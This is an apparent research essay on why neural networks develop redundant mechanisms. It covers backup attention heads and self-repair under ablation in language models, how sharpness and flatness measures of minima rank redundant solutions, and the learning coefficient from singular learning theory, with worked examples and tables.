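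They also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any test that examines one part at a time in the intact model. In the table above, removing head B leaves a lead of 10 whether B is inert or a backup, and only removing A can reveal which. Gong and colleagues therefore rank heads by how much the effect of removing them grows once the main heads are gone. In four groups of mechanisms, this ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12, so the method is much less reliable outside the circuit where the backups were already known.

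Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout may encourage backups but isn't necessary for them. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

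McGrath and colleagues remarked that such robustness looks like a waste of parameters, because nobody ablates a model in normal use. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, suggest that the backup heads may have other uses. On more general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model. They also start copying names if they receive the residual stream that the main heads normally read. Rushing and Nanda propose that an early head which completes a task also writes a signal that the task is done, so that a later head with the same ability acts only if the signal is missing. The later head would then be useful on other text, and its role as a backup would be a by-product. This could be consistent with a minimal-circuit prior, since the smallest circuit for *all* the training text might need both heads. The evidence is mixed, because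 they also observed informally that some basic kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

### Repair without a copy

Researchers usually detect self-repair by comparing how much a part of the network adds directly to the right answer's score with how much the score falls when they remove that part. If the fall is smaller than the direct contribution, something has compensated, though not necessarily a second mechanism.

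Suppose an early head adds $x$ to the score and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only $0.3x$. A researcher who expected a fall of $x$ might attribute the $0.7x$ difference to a backup, although the network contains no second mechanism for the job. Researchers call the subtraction "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

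Much of the Hydra effect turned out to be anti-erasure. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an early attention layer, other attention layers accounted for much of the response, but when they ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs subtracting less. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave this way. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most helpful neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

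Erasure also happens on a large scale in intact models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write into the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write partly against the layer before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Removing a layer from such a model therefore also removes some of the next layer's opposition to it. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

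Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal in steps. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ is the normal signal, 0 leaves no information about the verdict, and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured the contribution $E$ of parts further along. A backup that switches on when the signal fails would produce a flat line followed by a jump. What they found was close to a straight line,

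$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliable for 68 of 81 later parts and negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that these 52 contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at doses in between with a median error of 9% of each part's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law, all seven with negative slopes.

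A linear response is good evidence against a switch, but it doesn't rule out a copy. The backups of Gong and colleagues also responded gradually as more of the main heads were removed, and their contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, which implies a negative slope too. These backups supported the answer more after the removal, whereas a part whose contribution goes from −0.5 to 0 has only stopped opposing it. The sign of the contribution after the removal is therefore more informative about copies than the slope.

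Normalisation can produce apparent repair even if no later part changes its behaviour. Before a model converts the residual stream into scores, it divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the right token's score:

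$$\Delta = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}.$$

If the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They treat this figure as rough because the fraction varies wildly from token to token. Normalisation matters much less in some other settings. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they checked, and when Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

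Zero ablation can also cause errors by pushing a network into an unnatural state, as the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues shows. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. On this scale, 5 is a dose of 1, the midpoint 4 is a dose of 0, and 3 is a dose of −1. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, far beyond the signal for "false", although the researcher meant only to remove information. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

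Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate these effects with exact bookkeeping on the name-copying task. If $D$ is the contribution that the damage removes and $H$ is the fall in the right name's lead, then

$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $R$ is the release of heads that normally suppress the right name, $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is normalisation. After they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, total repair was 0.97, of which $B$ supplied 0.51, $R$ 0.32 and $N$ the remaining 0.14. Only $B$ can contain backups, and it also includes any anti-erasure outside the suppression heads.

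They then compared Pythia models of different sizes. They caused damage of about 0.8 in each model, then repeated the experiment while holding selected heads at their normal outputs so that those heads could not respond.

| Model | Damage $D$ | Fall in the lead | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
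| 12 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The small model repaired the damage completely, with a slight overshoot, but mostly by releasing suppression. Holding its backup heads fixed reduced the repair by only 0.15. The large model repaired much less overall, yet holding its backup heads fixed reduced the repair by 0.30. Total repair is therefore a poor guide to the amount of backup. These results also do not suggest that larger models lose their backups. Gupta and colleagues needed one head to cover 90% of the helpful response in a model with 1 billion parameters, and 34 heads in the one with 12 billion.

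### Many sufficient circuits, fewer copies

Circuits can also overlap, and GPT-2 small has a clear case of different parts doing the same job. When a prompt contains "John" twice, the model has to locate the first "John" to avoid repeating the name. Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend from the second "John" directly to the first, and two others that attend to the word just after the first. Both pairs appear to supply the position of the first "John" to the heads that steer attention away from it.

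Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for alternative circuits in networks small enough to allow it. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (which returns 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1), they found many subnetworks that computed XOR without error on their own. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* extends the result to pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and rarer when it was high.

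The number of sufficient circuits can be much larger than the number of separate copies. Suppose that ten heads each add 1 to the lead and that a lead of 6 is enough. Any six heads then form a sufficient circuit, and there are 210 ways to choose six from ten. But no two of these circuits are separate, because choosing one leaves only four heads, too few for another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a more general result by similar counting. A large network has so many possible subsets of connections that some with little overlap must add up to almost the same output, and if the model's decision has some margin, those subsets all give the same answer. This result follows from the number of subsets, so it doesn't show that training built the same mechanism twice.

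Researchers also disagree about whether the alternative circuits are equivalent. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs used to find circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found different circuits with the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits obtained under different analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. Two circuits that match on one measure may therefore be partial descriptions of a larger mechanism.

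### Removing a part is not a small parameter change

We can infer little about flatness or degeneracy from a backup alone, even a genuine one, because both concern small changes to the parameters. Setting a head's output to zero is equivalent to setting all its output weights to zero, which is usually a large change in one particular direction. Resampling ablation doesn't correspond to any parameter change, because the replacement output depends on a different input.

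A network can tolerate the removal of a part and still be very sensitive to small changes. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the network computes $100\max(a, b)$ with $a = b = 0.01$. Either part can be removed without changing the output, but raising $a$ by 0.01 doubles the output and increases the squared error from 0 to 1. The backup protects only against a part whose output is too small.

Conversely, a network can tolerate small changes to a parameter without having a backup for it. In the two-parameter network with loss $(ab-1)^2$, starting from $a = b = 1$, changing $a$ by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.0001, while setting $a$ to zero raises it to 1.

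Some theory connects removing neurons to the loss landscape. Doimo and colleagues describe dropout stability, which a network has if its training loss barely changes when half the neurons in each layer are removed at random. Other researchers have linked dropout stability to whether low-loss solutions are connected to one another, which concerns the large-scale shape of the landscape rather than its curvature at one point.

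Gupta and colleagues came closest to testing a small parameter change when they rounded the weights of selected heads to 4-bit numbers. The heads stay active, but each weight typically moves by a few per cent of the largest weight in its group. In the smallest Pythia model, the correct name's lead fell by 55% of the lost contribution, compared with 91% in the largest. Other parts of the network can therefore compensate for altered weights as well as for missing heads, at least in small models. The experiment doesn't measure flatness, because it changed only the selected heads, by one fixed amount, and recorded the name's lead instead of the training loss.

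## Flat minima and whether copies make a solution flatter

A second copy of a mechanism could make a network less sensitive to small errors in its weights, just as averaging reduces noise. If copies generally had this effect and training favored flat solutions, training would tend to produce copies even when they add parts. Whether copies make a solution flatter depends on how one measures flatness.

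### Trace and largest eigenvalue

At a minimum the loss has no slope, so its curvature determines how fast it rises nearby. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and a small change $\delta$ to the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^{\top}H\delta$. For the two-parameter network with loss $(ab-1)^2$, the Hessian at any point on the valley floor $ab=1$ is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

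Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its main directions, are 0 along the valley and $2(a^2+b^2)$ across it.

The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. With $N$ weights, a step of length $r$ raises the loss by at most about $\tfrac12 r^2\lambda_{\max}$, and by about $r^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/2N$ on average over random directions. At $(1,1)$ both measures equal 4, so a step of 0.01 raises the loss by at most 0.0002 and by 0.0001 on average.

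The two measures agree here because only one direction is curved. When many directions are curved, they can rank the same solutions differently. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, give an explicit example in which different notions of sharpness lead to misleading conclusions.

### Flatness as a short description

The usual reference for flat minima is a 1997 paper by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They had already set out its argument, which is about description length, in a shorter paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*.

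They start by fixing a tolerable error. Around any weights that meet it, they draw a box: weight $i$ may move by up to $\Delta_i$ in either direction, and all the weights may move at once, without the error exceeding the tolerance. Someone who wants to transmit the network only has to name a point inside the box. That takes about $-\log_2\Delta_i$ bits for weight $i$, and in total

$$B = -\sum_i \log_2 \Delta_i.$$

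A wider box means a shorter description, which should reduce overfitting according to the minimum description length principle. The algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of $B$.

The link to curvature is easiest to see with one weight. If the curvature is $h$ and the loss may rise by $\varepsilon$, the weight may move by $\Delta = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/h}$, so describing it takes $\tfrac12\log_2 h$ bits plus a constant. Quadrupling the curvature adds one bit. Flatness began as an estimate of description length, for a code that lists the weights to limited precision. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces the same principle to a 1993 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp.

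The trace is only a loose substitute for this number of bits, because the bits depend on the logarithms of the curvatures. Two directions with curvatures 4 and 4 require the same number of bits as two with curvatures 1 and 16, although the traces are 8 and 17. The formula also fails when a curvature is zero, as it is along a valley floor. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows that in such models degeneracy, rather than curvature, sets the leading term of the description length.

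Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments are directly relevant to copies because their search for flat minima removed surplus parts. In one task, a network had to learn from noisy examples whether a point lay to the right or left of a line. Ten networks trained the ordinary way eventually fit the outliers, and their error rates were 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier. Ten networks trained with the flat-minimum search were at most 0.25 points above it, and each kept only one working hidden unit. In another task, which one hidden unit could solve, ordinary training used two. The flat-minimum search switched one of them off with strong inhibitory connections.

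This is because a switched-off unit, like the idle neurons of Buzaglo and colleagues, has incoming weights that are free to vary, which makes the box much wider.

### The rescaling objection

A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If a network with one such unit computes $b\max(0,ax)$ and is trained to output 1 when the input is 1, its loss for positive $a$ is again $(ab-1)^2$. As before, multiplying $a$ by 10 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the trace rises from 4 at $(1,1)$ to about 200 at $(10,0.1)$ and about 20,000 at $(100,0.01)$.

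Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that if the Hessian at a minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network is not zero, there is an equivalent network whose Hessian has an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The two networks compute the same function, so they generalise equally well.

Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help, because it makes all minima equally flat. In the example, the region where the loss stays below $\varepsilon$ has area $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ln 10$ between $a=1$ and $a=10$, and the same area in each further tenfold range of $a$, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues think the problem arose when researchers moved from the original Bayesian arguments to flatness. Those arguments use a distance between probability distributions that, unlike flatness, does not depend on how one parametrises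 the network.

The bit count does better than the trace in this small case. At $(100,0.01)$, $b$ must be 100 times more precise than at $(1,1)$, but $a$ can have 100 times more error, so the total number of bits stays the same. This cancellation requires the same number of weights on both sides of the unit, which is rare in real layers.

One reply is to correct for the size of the weights. Relative flatness, which Henning Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared size of its weights. Despite the name, a smaller value means a flatter solution. For the second weight in the example, this gives $b^2\cdot 2a^2 = 2(ab)^2 = 2$ at every point on the valley floor.

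Another approach is to treat all the networks that rescaling connects as a single point, and measure curvature between these points. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, uses this idea to prove that if SGD is stable at a solution that fits the data exactly, the solution's flatness measure is at most $2B/\eta$, where $B$ is now the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate. A small value limits how much the output changes when the input changes. Under assumptions about how densely the training data cover the input space, this in turn limits the error on new data. The construction still requires a choice of how to measure distance between the merged points, so it removes the rescaling problem but not all dependence on parametrisation.

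Training may also rule out the extreme cases. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, study networks of purely linear layers trained with weight decay. They show that when each layer is a single weight, all the minima have the same Hessian eigenvalues, except at two target values. The point $(100,0.01)$ fits the data as well as $(1,1)$ does, but its squared weights add up to about 10,000 instead of 2, so weight decay rules it out.

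### Does flatness predict or cause good generalisation?

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that flatness matters. It uses grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to do well on new ones. In a small transformer learning modular arithmetic, relative flatness stayed poor throughout memorisation and improved sharply around when the network began to generalise.

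To test whether sharpness harms generalisation, they added a term to the loss that rewards it. An image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60% validation accuracy, compared with about 78% at best, and one trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet reached 38% instead of 43%. Accuracy recovered after they removed the term and applied standard regularisation. They note that the term conflicts with the ordinary loss and works well only while the network's predictions are uncertain. It may therefore have harmed training in ways other than through sharpness. They also report that encouraging flatness barely improves generalisation.

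Confidence complicates any such measure in classification. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows that arbitrarily flat solutions can fit the training data and still fail on new data, and that flatness guarantees generalization only when combined with low-confidence predictions. In the name-copying example, the curvature of the loss as a function of the right name's lead is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the right name. It falls from 0.0066 with one ordinary head to 0.00005 with two, because the model is more certain. One strong head lowers it by the same amount. A network that gains a copy can therefore look flatter because its confidence has increased, even if the duplication itself has no effect on flatness.

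Other work finds sharper solutions that generalise better. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at the worst nearby point. The regularised models were often sharper, even by measures that rescaling does not change, and often more accurate. Flatter models had smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised models, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. A correlation within one group of training runs can therefore vanish or reverse when one compares groups.

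The amount of training data matters in a similar way. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on 1%, 10% and 100% of the MNIST digits and compared them on the loss landscape of the smallest training set. They estimated the size of each low-loss region by moving in 500 random directions until the loss reached 0.1. The networks trained on more data generalised far better but lay in much smaller regions, which may explain why training on little data never finds such solutions. Networks trained on extra examples with wrong labels also lay in small regions, so a small region doesn't show that a network generalises well either.

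Fan and colleagues describe grokking in modular arithmetic as a steady move from a flat minimum to a sharp one, the opposite of what Han and colleagues report. To measure flatness, Fan and colleagues moved all the weights, while Han and colleagues looked at the curvature of one layer. Because the results conflict, I would not discuss a network's flatness without naming the measure.

Theoretical results also show that flatness does not always guarantee generalisation. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that even in convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, a flat minimum can do badly on new data while a sharp one does as well as possible. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found three kinds of case among two-layer ReLU networks.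 In the first, flatness guarantees generalisation. In the second, the flattest networks generalise poorly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In the third, the flattest networks can generalise poorly, but the algorithms still find networks that generalise well.

Flatness therefore seems to be a fair predictor among similar training runs but a poor general explanation. Its relevance to copies is even narrower, because when two mechanisms compute the same function, flatness could only affect which one training reaches.

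### One chain or eight

A small linear network shows what copies do to flatness when the function stays fixed. It has $k$ parallel chains, each of which multiplies the input by $L$ weights in turn, and it adds up their outputs. The correct output is the input itself, the loss is the squared error, and the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. If chain $i$ multiplies the input by $p_i$ overall, the loss is

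$$\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big)^2,$$

so the network is at a minimum whenever the shares $p_i$ add up to 1.

At a minimum the Hessian is $2gg^{\top}$, where $g$ lists the effect of each weight on the sum of the shares. The effect of a weight is the product of the other $L-1$ weights in its chain. Assume that all shares are positive and that the weights within a chain are equal, which for a given share gives both the smallest trace and the smallest sum of squares. Each weight is then $p_i^{1/L}$ and has an effect of $p_i^{1-1/L}$, so

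$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = 2L\sum_i p_i^{\,2-2/L}, \qquad \sum w^2 = L\sum_i p_i^{\,2/L}.$$

With the job split equally, $p_i = 1/k$, and these become

$$\mathrm{Tr}(H) = 2L\,k^{2/L-1}, \qquad \sum w^2 = L\,k^{1-2/L}.$$

The table compares one working chain and seven idle ones, whose weights are all zero, with eight working chains.

| Depth $L$ | Trace, one chain | Trace, eight chains | Sum of squares, one chain | Sum of squares, eight chains |
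|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.8 | 4 | 11.3 |

At depth 1 every weight, even a weight of zero, has an effect of 1, so the trace depends only on the number of slots. Weight decay penalises the sum of squares, so it favours sharing. At depth 2 neither the trace nor the sum of squares depends on the split.

From depth 3 on, splitting a chain into equal copies makes the solution flatter but increases the sum of squared weights. With $L=3$, one chain has three weights of 1, each with an effect of 1. Eight chains have 24 weights of ½, each with an effect of ¼. The squared effects add up to 1.5 instead of 3, which halves the trace, while the squared weights add up to 6 instead of 3. For equal splits, the product of the trace and the sum of squared weights is always $2L^2$, so reducing the trace by any factor increases the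 sum of squared weights by the same factor.

The same exponent appears in Kamber and Parhi's 2026 analysis. In a linear network of depth $L$, weight decay amounts to penalizing the overall map's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its main directions), each raised to the power $2/L$. At depth 3 or more, this power is below 1, so the penalty favours a few large singular values over many small ones.

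At each of these minima, the loss curves in only one direction in weight space, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace and gives the same ranking. For the same reason, the learning coefficient, a measure of degeneracy, is ½ at every split.

### The same copies under other measures

From depth 2 on, relative flatness does not depend on the number of copies. For the last layer, it is twice the product of the sum of the squared last weights and the sum of the squared signals that reach them. With $L=3$ and eight chains, the last weights are ½ and the signals ¼, so the sums are 2 and ½ and the measure is 2. One chain also gives 2. Jacot's simpler measure, which multiplies each weight by its effect, is $L$ at every split. Copies shrink the effects and enlarge the total weight, and these changes cancel in both measures.

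Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count is higher for the solution with copies. Suppose the multiplier may be off by 0.1. With eight working chains of depth 3, each of the 24 weights must be accurate to about 0.016, for a total of about 143 bits. With one working chain, its three weights must be accurate to about 0.01, but the 21 idle weights may be off by about 0.2, because the product of three small numbers is very small. The total is then about 66 bits. So the eight-chain solution has half the trace but needs more than twice as many bits, which fits the pruning in their experiments.

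The chains also have no connections between them, unlike the units of an ordinary network. Suppose we put the eight chains of depth 3 into a fully connected network with eight units in each hidden layer. The middle layer now has 64 weights, of which 56 are cross-connections set to zero. A small change to any of these would link two chains and change the output by ¼ of that amount. The cross-connections therefore add $2\cdot 56/16 = 7$ to the trace, raising it to 10, while one chain in the same network still has a trace of 6.

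No arrangement in such a network can have a trace below 6. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) derives the smallest possible trace for fully connected linear networks. For networks with a single input and output, like these, it is $2L$ in the units used here, however wide the network is. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) proves a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue that grows in proportion to depth. Separate chains avoid these limits only because they have no cross-connections.

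The fully connected network also allows another kind of duplication, in which all eight units in each hidden layer carry the same signal and every unit connects equally to every unit in the next layer. The trace is then 6 and the sum of squares is 3, the same as for one chain, so neither flatness nor weight decay favors or disfavors this arrangement. It resembles the clones that Doimo and colleagues found in wide classifiers, where many neurons carry overlapping information.

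| Measure at depth 3 | One working chain | Eight separate chains | Eight units sharing one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace, no cross-connections | 6 | 3 | not possible |
| Trace, fully connected | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Relative flatness, last layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 3 | 6 | 3 |

Redundancy therefore flattens the landscape for separate chains with at least three layers, as measured by the trace or the largest eigenvalue. It does not for chains with one or two layers, for the same chains inside a fully connected network, or under relative flatness or the bit count. Attention heads in one layer fall between separate chains and a fully connected network, because each head has its own weights but all of them read from and write to the same residual stream.

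### Different inputs, several tasks and nonlinear units

The chains above all take the same input. If each takes its own uncorrelated input, the Hessian splits into one block per chain. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) derives this for depth 2, where the largest eigenvalue then depends only on the strongest chain, while the trace sums over all of them. A rough calculation in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) suggests that minimising the largest eigenvalue amounts to minimising the largest coefficient, which spreads the solution over many inputs. Minimising the trace amounts to minimising the sum of the absolute coefficients, which tends to concentrate the solution on a few inputs. Minimising these two standard measures of flatness can thus lead to opposite solutions.

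When a network has several tasks, chains used as copies for one task are unavailable for the others. Suppose eight separate chains of depth 3 are split between two independent tasks of the kind above. Four chains for each task give a total trace of 7.6 and a largest eigenvalue of 3.8, while seven for one and one for the other give a trace of 9.1 and a largest eigenvalue of 6. Even where copies flatten the landscape, a network with many tasks and limited width has few chains to spare for each.

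Nonlinear units change what counts as a copy. A chain of ReLU units responds only to inputs of one sign, so a network that must reproduce both positive and negative inputs needs at least two chains. Removing either one breaks the function on half of the inputs, and strengthening the other cannot make up for the loss.

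## Degeneracy and the volume of parameter space that copies occupy

Splitting a job among parallel chains changed the curvature of the loss but left the learning coefficient at ½. This coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. It describes how much of parameter space gives a low loss, so it can help estimate how often a learner that draws parameters at random would end up with copies.

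### The volume law

Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the fraction of parameter space in which the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number, and when it is 1 the logarithm disappears.

If the loss is $w^2$ for a single parameter, it stays below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \sqrt\varepsilon$, so the volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\lambda = \tfrac12$. If $N$ parameters each add their own square, the low-loss region is a ball of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and $\lambda = N/2$. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example, in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, of a model with ten parameters whose loss is a sum of only eight squares. The other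 two parameters can take any value without changing the loss, so $\lambda = 4$.

The coefficient $\lambda$ is at most $N/2$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A smooth loss rises at most quadratically near its minimum, so the low-loss region contains a ball with radius proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the region's volume cannot shrink faster than $\varepsilon^{N/2}$. A smaller $\lambda$ means more degeneracy. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters.

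### Why a smaller coefficient wins as data accumulate

After $n$ examples, a Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by its prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss on those examples. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ have lost nearly all their weight. The total weight of a region is therefore about $e^{-nL}\,V(1/n)$, with $L$ now the lowest loss in the region. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

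$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n.$$

Aoyagi (2025) derives the $\lambda$ and $m$ terms in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. The region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior probability.

Suppose two regions fit the data equally well, one with $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and the other with $\lambda = 1$. If their constants $c$ are equal, the first has $\sqrt n$ times the weight of the second, which is a factor of 100 after 10,000 examples and 1,000 after a million.

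A difference in loss eventually outweighs any difference in $\lambda$, because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$. If one region has a coefficient lower by 2 but a loss higher by 0.001, it dominates up to about 20,000 examples, after which the more accurate region dominates. With enough data, a copy that lowers the loss is therefore favored, as under the two-part code, and the coefficient decides only between solutions with the same loss.

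Solutions with the same loss may compute different functions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore propose a "behavioral loss", which measures how far a network's outputs are from those of the trained network. All parameter settings with zero behavioral loss give the same outputs on the training data, so researchers can use it to compare mechanisms for the same function.

These predictions concern Bayesian learning. Murfet says there is no rigorous justification yet for applying them to training by gradient descent, although his group has seen similar stages in the training of small language models.

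### Degeneracy is different from low curvature

If the curvature in one direction falls by a factor of 100, the low-loss region becomes ten times as wide in that direction at every $\varepsilon$. This changes the constant $c$ but not $\lambda$. If the loss stops depending on that direction, $\lambda$ falls by ½, and the volume increases by a factor that grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

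With limited data the two can look alike. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with the loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is small. For $c = 0.1$, the two terms are equal at $w = 0.1$, where the loss is 0.0002. The volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ at much higher losses, where the fourth power dominates, and like $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ at much lower losses, where the quadratic term dominates. They suggest choosing the scale of $\varepsilon$ to suit the question instead of always taking the limit $\varepsilon \to 0$.

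Smooth changes of coordinates do not affect $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ avoids the rescaling objection of Dinh and colleagues. For the loss $(ab-1)^2$, $\lambda$ is ½ at every minimum, although the trace of the Hessian varies enormously between minima.

Trained networks can become more degenerate and sharper at the same time. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 53 and tracked the estimated $\lambda$ and the trace across 100 random seeds. Both peaked before the networks began to generalise, then fell. Once accuracy had levelled off, the estimated $\lambda$ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise.

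### The volume of five small arrangements

Suppose each part of a network has a single adjustable error $w$ between 0 (perfect) and 1 (useless), and every value is equally likely before training. In the last row of the table, $w$ is instead the share of the job that the part does.

| Arrangement | Loss | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Volume at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ | Volume at $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
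| One mechanism | $w_1^2$ | ½ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Two parts, both necessary | $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.00000079 | 0.0000000079 |
| Backup, either suffices | $(w_1w_2)^2$ | ½ | 2 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |
| Majority of three | $(w_1w_2 + w_2w_3 + w_1w_3)^2$ | ¾ | 1 | 0.000065 | 0.0000021 |
| Shared job | $(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$ | ½ | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.00020 |

The last two columns can be used to check the exponents. When $\varepsilon$ falls by a factor of 100, the volume should fall by a factor of about $100^\lambda$, which is 10, 100 or 32 for the values of $\lambda$ in the table. The backup's volume falls by a factor of only 7.7 because of the logarithm.

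With one mechanism, the loss is below $10^{-6}$ when $w_1$ is below 0.001, so the volume is 0.001. A second slot whose setting has no effect changes neither the volume nor $\lambda$.

With two necessary parts, the low-loss region is a quarter of a disc with radius 0.001. Here $\lambda$ equals half the parameter count, so there is no degeneracy.

**Backup.** If two parts fail independently and the job fails only when both do, their errors multiply. With $s = \sqrt\varepsilon$, the region where $w_1w_2 \le s$ has area

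$$s\left(1 + \ln\tfrac1s\right),$$

which is 0.0079 for $s = 0.001$. The loss is zero on the two lines $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0$, which meet at a corner. At the corner one can move along either line, but not along both at once.

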